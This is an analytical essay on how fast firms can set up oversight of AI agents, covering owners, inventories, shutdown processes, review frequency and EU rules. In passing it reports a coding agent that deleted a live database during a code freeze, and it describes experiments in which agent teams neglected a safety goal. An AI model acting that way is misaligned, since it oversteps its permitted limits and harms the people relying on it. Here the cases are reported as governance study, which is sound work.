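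The benchmark survey has the flaws described earlier for chief data officers, and the change it shows is small. Even if the survey had sampled firms at random, about 125 in 2025 and 110 in 2026, chance could move the share by 12 points in either direction. The two figures would be consistent with an adoption time of six years or with no growth. Many firms may also never want the post. *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale* (Werner, 2026) reports that only a little more than half of the respondents thought the role should exist. If 55% of firms ever create it, the same figures imply that the post would take about 10 years to spread from 10% to 90% of those firms.

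We can safely conclude that more firms have a chief AI officer than a year ago. The Official Board counted six times as many senior AI roles of all kinds in October 2025 as in June 2024. AI governance jobs grew more slowly, by 17% in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index as reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Neither 2 years nor 19 is a usable estimate of the speed. The true share of large firms with a chief AI officer is probably below the survey's 38.5%, because the survey overstated the share with a chief data officer every time it could be compared with an outside count.

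Even with an exact count of chief AI officers, we would know little about oversight. The chief AI officers IBM surveyed in 2025 said their firms had created the post mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. At the furniture firm, an executive with that job would want the refund agent to handle more requests, and someone else would have to notice that it was ignoring the Christmas returns policy.

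### Who has the job now?

When asked who is in charge of AI, people tend to name their own office. Most respondents to the benchmark survey lead data or AI, and 69.1% said that the data chief's office or a combined digital and AI office was in charge. The National Law Review presents this as the usual arrangement in firms without a chief AI officer. But 72% of chief executives told the consultancy BCG that they were the main decision maker on AI, twice the share a year earlier. Both groups may be right, since a chief executive can decide how much to spend while the data office runs the systems. Neither answer identifies the person who has to act when an agent goes wrong.

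ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked that question more directly in a poll of more than 3,400 people who work in audit, security, privacy and similar fields. When asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know.

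Financial firms in Britain are used to regulators asking who is accountable, but most still divide responsibility for AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were using AI and 84% reported having a person accountable for their approach to it, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) notes that most reported three or more accountable people or bodies. The regulators planned to repeat the survey in 2026, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

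Some researchers doubt that one executive should lead AI for long. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) describes AI as having no single owner and cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that calls for four senior executives to lead it jointly. It also relays the case of a specialist office that grew to more than 100 full-time staff, whose cost turned every business case negative. The proposed remedy is to appoint a chief AI officer for a fixed term, to build up skills and then hand them over to the rest of the firm. If firms followed this advice, the share with a chief AI officer would rise and then fall, and the fall could mean that the handover had worked.

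Beulen and Dans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Mechanisms*, interviewed 23 chief data officers and people in equivalent posts, mostly in the Americas and Europe, between February and April 2025. Twelve compared owning an AI model to owning data. As with data, the model owner is a senior manager in the business with many other duties, and a model steward looks after the system day to day. Nine worked in financial services, where firms have had data owners for years, so the comparison may have come easily to them.

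Model ownership is less developed than the data ownership it was copied from. One interviewee thought model owners were less established than data owners. Another interviewee's organisation had not formally defined the role, so setting priorities took longer and the data scientists did not have enough to do. Model stewards are also hard to recruit, because other employers want the same skills. Three interviewees would assign ownership centrally, to an AI officer or the risk department. Beulen and Dans treat this as an alternative for firms whose business managers cannot do the job.

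The interviewees generally liked the idea of an AI steering committee that would approve projects and enforce policy. One objected that with a committee, no single person can be held responsible, which is close to what Hansen and Wang wrote about "everybody's responsibility" in 1991. Others worried that committees are slow.

In September 2025, Beulen and Dans also ran a one-hour workshop on AI agents with 31 European data chiefs, who rated five statements from 1 to 7. The need for greater business involvement scored highest, at 5.8, followed by more work for model and data stewards, at 5.4. More auditing scored lowest, at 4.4. The data chiefs seem to expect the work to move from specialists to the departments, as it did with data quality.

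The study is better evidence of what data chiefs believe than of what their firms do. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, Dans works for a data company, and nobody inspected the arrangements the interviewees described.

### Agents first, lists later

In the benchmark survey, 39.1% of firms ran AI in production at scale, and another 54.5% had it in limited production. The at-scale share was 4.7% two years earlier, so its log-odds rose by 2.57 over that period, which gives an adoption time of about 3.4 years.

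Company filings suggest a slower rise. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the passages about AI in the annual reports of about 500 large US companies, from 1 (no sign of use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded in the business). US law prohibits materially false statements in these reports, so companies have reason not to exaggerate. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI used in production, with financial results expected). Their combined share rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025, which implies an adoption time of about 8 years.

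The scoring is strict. A company that uses AI in its operations but doesn't mention money gets a 3, and some companies may write little about AI. The data and AI executives who answer the benchmark survey have a reason to overstate progress, because putting AI to work at scale is their job. The true figure is probably in between. Smaller firms are further behind, and the US Census Bureau found in April 2026 that 19.8% of US businesses had used AI in any function in the previous two weeks.

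Figures for agents alone are rarer. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) repeats a finding by the consultancy KPMG that deployment of agents rose from 11% to 42% of organisations between the first and third quarters of 2025. At that rate, agents would go from 10% to 90% of firms in about 15 months, though some of those deployments were probably small trials. The paper mainly reviews peer-reviewed research on governing agents, and nearly all of the 21 papers it covers are conceptual, so one has to rely on surveys to find out what firms do.

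Several of these come from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association that often works with software vendors. One survey, run with the vendor Strata, covered lists of agents and access to systems. Another, of 445 IT and security staff, covered ownership, and the vendor Zenity was a partner in it, according to Zenity's *Enterprise AI Security Report* (2026). The vendor Token Security commissioned a survey of 418 people, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. All three vendors sell products for the problems these surveys cover. ISACA has a milder interest, since it sells training and qualifications in AI auditing.

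| What oversight needs | What respondents reported | Who asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of agents | 21% keep one in real time, 32% keep one that is not, 32% plan one within a year, 8% have none | Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata |
| A trail | 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system everywhere | Cloud Security Alliance, with Strata |
| A named owner | 15% say that more than three-quarters of their agents have a defined owner | Cloud Security Alliance, with Zenity |
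| Someone watching | 36% say people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% say people review some afterwards, 20% don't know | ISACA |
| A way to stop | 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly | ISACA |

The ownership figure comes from a summary on Business Wire, which also reports that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unapproved agents. These agents are unlikely to have owners. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a separate survey of 228 IT and security staff, which found that responsibility for what agents can log into was also scattered.

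Firms also overestimate how well they can see their AI agents. In Token Security's survey, 68% of organisations reported high visibility of their agents, and 82% had found agents they did not know about in the past year, according to BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds*. At least half of the organisations must therefore have both reported high visibility and found unknown agents. Some may have become confident only after finding those agents, but a list of agents would still be more reliable than their confidence.

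The most worrying evidence is about stopping an agent, and it comes from the largest poll. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 12% had a regularly tested one.

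Some respondents who answered "don't know" may work at firms with a process that their own department hasn't heard about. But these are auditors and security staff, whom colleagues would probably call in an emergency. At the furniture firm, an off switch that only one IT technician knows about is not much use if that technician is off work on a Saturday in December. Banks may not be much better prepared. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America: "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control."

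AI policies are spreading faster than tested controls, but still slowly. In ISACA's polls, the share of organisations with a formal, comprehensive AI policy rose from 28% to 38% in a year, which implies an adoption time of about 10 years. These figures show only whether a policy document exists.

### What does 88.7% mean?

In the benchmark survey, 88.7% of firms said they had AI safeguards and guardrails in place, but nobody seems to have checked. Quinn's *How Are Tech Execs Investing in AI in 2026?* describes the respondents as "senior AI and data executives", and many of them run the arrangements they were reporting on. The furniture firm could truthfully say yes if its agent can't refund more than £500 at a time, or if its staff website includes an AI policy. Neither would stop the agent from refusing refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

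A rougher test is whether firms can produce evidence. In a survey of 525 US professionals, 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI audit but only 27% were ready for one (O'Bannon, 2026, *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*). Schellman, which sponsored the survey and decided what "ready" meant, sells audits and so benefits from a wide gap. Even so, Deloitte's *The Tech C-suite Reset* (2026) found a similar pattern among 662 technology leaders. While 81% were confident that their organisation could deploy and govern AI at scale, 75% thought its processes had to change within 12 to 18 months.

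Regulators can get better evidence than vendors because they can demand documents. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed how firms in all its sectors used and oversaw AI. It concluded that governance, risk management and assurance were falling behind adoption, according to RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance*. The regulator had no product to sell, and its conclusion agrees with the vendors' surveys.

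Some of the oversight that firms lack may be impractical. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which had recommended the banks' 2016 deadline, published draft advice on AI in finance. It accepted that people can't continuously watch every decision as the number of agents grows, and recommended adding AI systems that monitor other AI, as The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports. One of Beulen and Dans's interviewees wanted to keep people out of the process as much as possible because they add cost. The share of organisations where people approve most AI actions, reported as 36%, may therefore fall as firms use more agents. That alone would not show that oversight had got worse, because a firm that checks a sample of decisions could oversee its agents better than one where a tired clerk approves everything.

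### Are there fewer mistakes?

Surveys now count agents' mistakes, but there is no baseline to compare the counts with. According to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, an IBM survey found that organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in a year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. About 17% of them, or nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. In Token Security's survey, 65% of organisations had an incident in the past year, and 61% of those reported exposed data.

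The number of reported incidents may rise at first when a firm appoints an agent owner, as with the steward's mismatched addresses. A firm with no list of agents can report few incidents because it doesn't know about them. Comparing the share of wrong decisions in random samples taken before and after the appointment would show whether the owner reduced errors, but no survey here measured that share.

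Some of IBM's figures do favour oversight. It reports that firms have 29% lower losses from AI irregularities if they build the rules into the systems that run their AI, instead of relying on staff to interpret a policy. But IBM sells software for doing this, and well-run firms are more likely both to adopt such rules and to avoid losses. IBM also estimates that firms with a chief AI officer had a 10% greater return on their AI spending in 2025, but only 5% in 2026. Return on spending doesn't measure whether an agent treats customers correctly.

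In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Garg (2026), in *Who Owns the Agent When It Acts on Your Data?*, argues that the hard part afterwards was working out who was accountable. Data governance assumed that every change to a record could be traced to a person, but that assumption fails when one agent passes a task to another or several agents share a login. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents from humans.

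Garg, a consultant at Deloitte, wants firms to give every agent a human owner and to retire any agent they can't connect to a named person or team. Garg also wants firms to be able to cut off an agent everywhere within 60 seconds, with one action. Only about a third of ISACA's respondents thought they could do this within 60 minutes.

### What the EU will require, and when

Evidence from public agencies in Germany suggests that firms may not put people in charge of AI agents until a law makes them. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency, and found that well-established oversight of digital projects generally existed only where the law required it. Data protection officers, whom the law requires, could veto a project. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. Some project teams cut back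 their plans before showing them to the compliance staff. All six officials had taken a course on AI that one of the researchers coordinated, so their agencies may be more interested in AI than most.

The EU's AI Act would supply such a requirement for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, exam marking and deciding who gets credit. The furniture firm's refund agent would probably fall outside the category. An agent that decided whether a customer could pay for a sofa in instalments would probably fall inside it, because it would be judging whether that person is creditworthy. The firm would then have to:

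- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and give them the support they need;
- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- suspend the system if it may endanger people's health, safety or basic rights, and tell the supplier and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell employees before using such a system on them at work.

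The supplier has a matching duty to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. Together these rules cover much of what the surveys found missing, including a person to oversee the system, an audit trail and a way to shut it off. They don't require a chief AI officer or a named owner for every agent, and Raji and Bashir point out that neither the EU nor the United States has a framework specifically for agents.

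Firms were due to comply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that firms needed technical standards that were not ready. That is a better reason for choosing a date than matching another rule, which was the reason for the banks' 2016 deadline. But a firm that started early because of the original date can now put the work off for up to 16 more months.

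Few firms seem ready. In The Conference Board's *Governing AI 2026*, 9% of 130 executives, mostly at listed US companies, said their company was very prepared to comply with AI rules. The share of S&P 500 companies that list AI as a risk in their disclosures rose from 12% to 83% over two years, an adoption time of two and a half years. Adding a paragraph to an annual report is quick, but the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise grew more slowly, from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025.

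## Which steps can be shortened for AI agents, and which cannot?

Few firms can yet list their AI agents or stop one quickly, but some of the work of fixing this should go faster than it did for data. Software can find agents, enforce limits on them and monitor them continuously. It helps much less with deciding how many mistakes are acceptable, or with getting departments to accept that somebody else may switch off an agent they depend on. Firms will also learn some lessons only after a particular event happens, however much they spend.

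### Are agents enough like data?

AI agents share the features that made data hard to look after. The clerk who leaves a flat number out of an address doesn't have to deal with the failed delivery, and the technician who connects a refund agent doesn't lose the money when it issues a wrong refund, so the people who could prevent the harm rarely feel it. The quality needed also depends on the use. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time may be good enough to sort emails by topic but not to freeze bank accounts. As with addresses, several departments each have a small part of the responsibility for an agent.

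Benfeldt, Persson and Madsen (2020), in *Data Governance as a Collective Action Problem*, help to explain why nobody takes on responsibility that is spread so thinly. In a collective action problem, people who each act in their own short-term interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In 2017 the researchers held group interviews with 34 people from 13 Danish municipalities, many of which wanted to combine everything they knew about each citizen. Every department stood to gain, but each would have had to change how it worked first. "The departments simply don't collaborate," said one financial consultant. A shared list of agents has the same weakness, because everyone benefits from a complete list but each department has to spend time on its own entries.

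The differences between data and agents matter more for speed than the similarities. Bad data does harm only when someone uses it, but a badly set up refund agent does harm from its first day, so the firm has less time to get ready. The firm can also learn faster, because if an agent makes hundreds of decisions a day, anyone who reviews them will see its common mistakes within a week.

Agents can also change overnight. A corrected address stays correct until the customer moves, but when a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, what the firm learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on two programming tasks, using five models from the AI company Anthropic. With the most capable model, the gap in safety between team and single agent was the widest of the five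 on one task and the narrowest on the other. A firm that had tested one model on one job would have learned little about the next. Each update could therefore force a firm to relearn some of what it knew about its agents, which would delay reliable oversight.

Complete records, however, should shorten monitoring and learning considerably for AI agents, provided that someone reads them. Nobody can reconstruct why a clerk left out a flat number three years ago, but software can store every message an agent read, every system it opened and every payment it made. For *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), 18 practitioners spent an hour with four AI agents that handled customers' orders, producing 371 such records, some with failures that the researchers had planted. The researchers looked for patterns in the agents' behaviour and asked the practitioners how useful the results were. They did not test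 whether the method reduces errors, and only one of the 18 practitioners was an expert in AI.

### Naming owners and listing agents

Naming an owner is quick. Federal agencies filled a required AI post within 60 days, and a firm could probably name owners in one afternoon meeting for all the agents it knows about.

Agents that a firm doesn't know about are harder to deal with. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent may exist only for the length of one task. If somebody has to register each agent before it starts, staff will skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the queue. The paper recommends using software to search for the agents a firm has, because a control system that covers only registered agents misses the ones most likely to cause trouble. For agents that last a few minutes, the owner would probably have to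 be responsible for the program that creates them.

The US government requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year, but these lists depend on people filling in forms, and progress has been slow. GAO found that five agencies gave complete information on every use they reported for the 2022 financial year. Another 15 had gaps or errors, and two lists included systems that turned out not to be AI. The Small Business Administration published no list from 2021 to 2024 and released its first, with seven entries, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency kept an internal list in 2024 but did not publish it, which it blamed on missing documentation and staff turnover.

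Yearly lists also go out of date. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, so at least 48% of the 2024 entries were new.

Software should be better than forms for listing AI agents. Almost all of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted a list of agents before anything else. The paper, by researchers at the AI governance vendor Credo AI, proposes that software create a card for each agent directly from the platform it runs on, showing the agent's owner, abilities, connected systems and degree of autonomy. Software can fill in most of the card by reading settings, but the listed owner has to be someone who has agreed to do the job.

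A list of agents achieves little by itself, at least in a simulation. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) modelled three imaginary hospitals that began with 4, 10 and 22 agents and added more over six months. Each month, some agents ran into trouble at random, for example by losing their owner or seeing more patient data than they needed. The study compared no governance, a list of agents alone, general risk management, and a full programme with enforced rules, logs and automatic retirement of old agents, and ran each combination 1,000 times. The list alone caught 9% of the cases in which an agent saw too much patient data, against 68% for the full programme, and 4% of conflicts between agents, against 63%.

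These figures come from the researchers' assumptions about how well each arrangement would catch each kind of trouble, not from a real hospital, so the poor result for the list mostly follows from those assumptions. The assumption about the list is reasonable, though, because knowing that an agent exists doesn't stop it from doing anything.

Prakash and colleagues also varied how quickly the full programme took hold. When it reached 97% of its possible effect by the sixth month, agents caused 0.111 incidents each per month. A faster start lowered this rate only to 0.106, but when the programme stalled at about 74%, the rate was 0.186. They write that stalling erased about 80% of the benefit.

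Their other figures suggest a smaller loss from stalling. The full programme cut incidents by about 60%, which implies a rate of about 0.28 with no governance, so the stalled programme would still have delivered about 55% of the reduction. By either estimate, the loss from stalling was far larger than the gain from hurrying. But the researchers chose the adoption curves themselves, so a hospital can't use the model to work out how fast it could move along one.

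### Setting permissions

An agent usually runs with the access rights of whoever created it. A healthcare professional interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* warned that if someone who is allowed to see patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can see the records through the agent. At the furniture firm, a finance manager's agent could give a sales clerk access to the payroll in the same way.

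Firms can't prevent this by approving a list of actions in advance, because the model chooses its actions as it works. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* concludes that software must check each action just before it happens. It adds that even a perfectly well-behaved agent would need limits, because its authority comes from the firm that uses it, not from the model's good behaviour.

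Existing data teams have a head start here. According to TechTarget's *How AI changes data governance roles and responsibilities*, they are moving from reviewing access requests one at a time to writing rules that software applies to thousands of requests from people and machines. Steve Touw, co-founder of the software company Immuta, says companies now provide data faster and with less risk. He gives no figures, and Immuta sells the software, but the case for the method doesn't depend on his claim. Once the furniture firm has a rule that the agent may not refund more than £500, software can apply it a thousand times a day at almost no cost.

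Somebody still has to choose the £500. One manager can do that in a minute, but if finance wants £100 and customer service wants £1,000, the choice has to wait until they agree.

### How many errors are acceptable?

The same difficulty is worse for error rates, because the goals behind them often conflict. One of the tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues set was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

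(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient

Even a program that never treated a healthy patient would have gone over the budget. The researchers set the budget that low to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. In a real hospital, a person should make that choice.

The furniture firm has a milder version of the problem. The stricter its refund agent is, the more honest customers it turns away and the fewer dishonest ones it pays. AI could shorten the preparation by running last year's requests through the agent at several settings and showing the managers what the firm would have lost at each. But AI can't determine how many honest customers it is worth turning away to prevent one false claim.

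Departments may not be equally ready to discuss data, and a rule for the whole organisation has to wait until the least prepared one is ready. In the Danish municipalities, according to Benfeldt and colleagues, staff who dealt with employment had years of experience with data. But when one municipality's IT staff went to discuss a digital strategy with the people responsible for elderly care, those people thought the meeting was about which computers and phones they would get.

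### Why a monthly review is too slow

Once a firm has defined an error, the number it makes before anyone notices depends on how often someone looks:

errors before a review = actions per day × error rate × days between reviews

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. It would make 1,000 × 0.005 × 30 = 150 errors between monthly reviews, but only 5 between daily reviews. The table also shows what happens if a new model or a new returns policy raises the error rate to 5%.

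| Review | Errors already made at 0.5% | Errors already made at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every quarter (90 days) | 450 | 4,500 |
| Every month (30 days) | 150 | 1,500 |
| Every week | 35 | 350 |
| Every day | 5 | 50 |
| Every hour, around the clock | 0.2 | 2 |

Data governance usually runs at the pace of the first two rows. Ciba's data owners met monthly. Results for America, a non-profit, describes a data board at a US federal department that also meets monthly. The charter of Des Moines Public Schools' *Data & IT Governance Steering Committee* requires at least one meeting a quarter. These bodies mostly set policy, and a month is a sensible interval for that, but it becomes a problem if a firm adds its AI agents to the same agenda.

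One-off approvals, like those in the German public bodies, cannot replace frequent reviews. Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to produce events that need attention far too often for a separate unit to handle, so the department using an agent would have to do much of the monitoring. The officials they interviewed said that staff outside the digital units were already busy and often had few digital skills.

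A daily review doesn't have to cover everything. If a clerk takes three minutes to check a refund, checking all 1,000 would take fifty hours, but checking a random sample of 100 would take five. At an error rate of 0.5%, the sample would contain no errors on about 61% of days (0.995 to the hundredth power), so the clerk could learn very little from a clean day. At 5%, a sample would be clean less than once in a hundred days. A daily sample is therefore good for detecting a sudden breakdown, and a month of samples together gives a fair estimate of the ordinary error rate. This assumes that errors are spread evenly across requests, but the Christmas error affects only one kind, so the clerk should also sample each kind separately.

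Even an hourly check is too slow for some systems. On 1 August 2012, automated trading software (not AI) malfunctioned at Knight Capital, a US broker. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and old code on that server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

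Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, when there was still time to fix it, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen did not show limits. Software can continuously compare each number with a limit, but the firm has to decide beforehand what happens when the software finds a breach.

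### Who may stop an agent?

Knight's engineers could have disconnected the system, but they had no guidance on when to do so. They looked for the fault while the software went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

Money can speed up the technical work behind the 60-second shutdown that Garg wants, since modern login systems can give each agent its own credentials to revoke. It is harder to get a sales director to accept that a duty manager may shut off the sales agent on a Saturday in December without calling first. If the duty manager has to ask, the shutdown can take a whole weekend.

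Teams made up entirely of AI agents provide evidence on what kind of authority works. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues had a manager agent divide the programming among eight other agents. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of patients than those a single agent wrote alone, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and by about one point with an older model. In transcripts scored by a language model, team members tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points, small enough to be chance, after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

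The researchers tried several remedies for what they call diffusion of responsibility. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and a group chat helped partially, and only with some models. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the share of patients caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety goals, the gain was 32 points. This combination was the only remedy that reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead alone gave uneven results, and combining the lead with the document again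 worked best.

Firms had a similar experience when they made data quality everybody's responsibility. The study of agent teams tested only Anthropic's models, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other models.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how fast people can make such a change. The researchers gave the safety lead its authority in one instruction, and no other agent objected. In a firm, the equivalent instruction takes power away from colleagues who may well object. A firm could still benefit from quickly adding an AI safety lead to a team of agents, but it would need a person to answer for the result.

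### Learning from incidents

A firm can have a complete record and still not ask the right question about it. Ten months before its collapse in August 2012, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that Knight never considered whether it could stop wrong orders from any system, whatever the cause. Knight could have raised that question in a meeting, without any new technology.

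Firms can also learn from corrections, but they tend to lose them in emails. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) designed a record to keep them in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*. Their main example comes from heating and cooling equipment, where someone has to label each sensor before monitoring software can interpret its readings. One sensor's name includes "DISCH", short for discharge. An AI agent that sees only the name argues that the sensor measures air leaving the unit. Another agent reads the manual, which places the sensor where different streams of air mix.

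The software scores each argument, and a label's score is the total for it minus the total against it. The two labels score almost the same, 0.045 for discharge air and 0.044 for mixed air. The human steward then rejects an objection to "mixed air" that rests only on the abbreviation, which raises that label's score to 0.821. When the steward adds an argument citing the manual, the label's score rises to 1.758. The record keeps the rejected objection, the reason for rejecting it and the steward's name. In the full design, agents would look up this decision when the next unit of the same model arrived.

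Such a record might also reduce the effect of model updates. If a clerk at the furniture firm overruled the refund agent and wrote down that the return period is sixty days over Christmas, a new model could read the note, which it couldn't do if the clerk had only remembered the rule.

The system is still mostly a design. The working version took a single sensor name through the full process using invented data, and it doesn't yet feed new decisions back to the agents. Akhtar and Freeman say nobody has measured the effect on stewards' workload or the quality of decisions. They also warn that the scores are not probabilities, partly because the agent that writes an argument also sets its starting score. Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the system uses.

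Rare events still limit how much the process can be shortened, as they did for the yearly closing of accounts, because no record covers a situation that has not happened yet.

### Outside checks

Auditors of AI agents have less to build on than Sarbanes-Oxley auditors had. Schmitz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no formal method for auditing agents was well established.

Outsiders also have little to examine. *The CASE Framework* (2026) scored companies' agent deployments from what the companies had published, and every one came out at the lowest level. These scores are minimums, because a deployment's weakest area sets its overall level and companies rarely publish the evidence that would earn a higher one. But the paper also found no tools that monitor how agents affect one another, a gap that better disclosure would not fix.

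An internal certificate is quicker but easy to get wrong. The market access rule required Knight's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls complied. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, without noticing the difference. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The written description of the controls was due in July 2011, and Knight was still adding important parts to it a year later.

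AI could gather evidence for auditors and test far more decisions than they could read. AI would not by itself produce a shared standard or an auditor whose judgement courts and customers accept. But auditors who examine the same supplier's agent at many firms may learn its faults quickly.

### Does AI speed up the slow part?

AI could take over much of this work. On the imaginary site that Akhtar and Freeman describe, 18 of 247 sensor names would need a full review, and a steward would check the other 229 more briefly. That would save a lot of time for stewards who otherwise face thousands of doubtful cases. Many firms also already have the data owners, committees and agreed definitions that firms in the 1990s had to invent. Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, an association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, told TechTarget that agents may change the knowledge these jobs require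 more than the jobs themselves. The cost of a wrongly refused refund is also obvious, which should make it easier to win managers' support than it was for BT's data team before it had figures in pounds.

Sceptics can answer that computers sped up the clerical side of data work long ago, yet Ciba still ended up with duplicate records, partly because it had too few people who could say which ones should match. One IT architect in Denmark told Benfeldt and colleagues that a reporting system had been three years in the making, and that it had taken a long time to persuade managers to spend even a little on it. AI can draft a compromise between two departments but can't commit either of them to it, and each AI steward is another agent that needs an owner. A data office that never got sales and billing to agree on an address would also struggle to stop an agent that sales relies on.

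Both sides could be right about their own part of the work, so the overall speedup depends on how large each part was. Suppose a firm took ten years to look after its data properly, with four years spent on clerical work and tools and six on agreement and authority. If AI made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the total would fall to 6.4 years. If the split had been eight and two, it would fall to 2.8. Nobody has measured the split, but BT, Ciba and the Danish municipalities all struggled to win managers' cooperation, which makes the first split more plausible to me.

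A firm can also narrow what people have to agree on. If the furniture firm starts with only the refund agent, the heads of customer service, finance and IT have to agree on one returns policy, one error rate and one off switch, which they could probably do within a month. Rules for every agent in every department would also need the consent of people whose work doesn't involve refunds.
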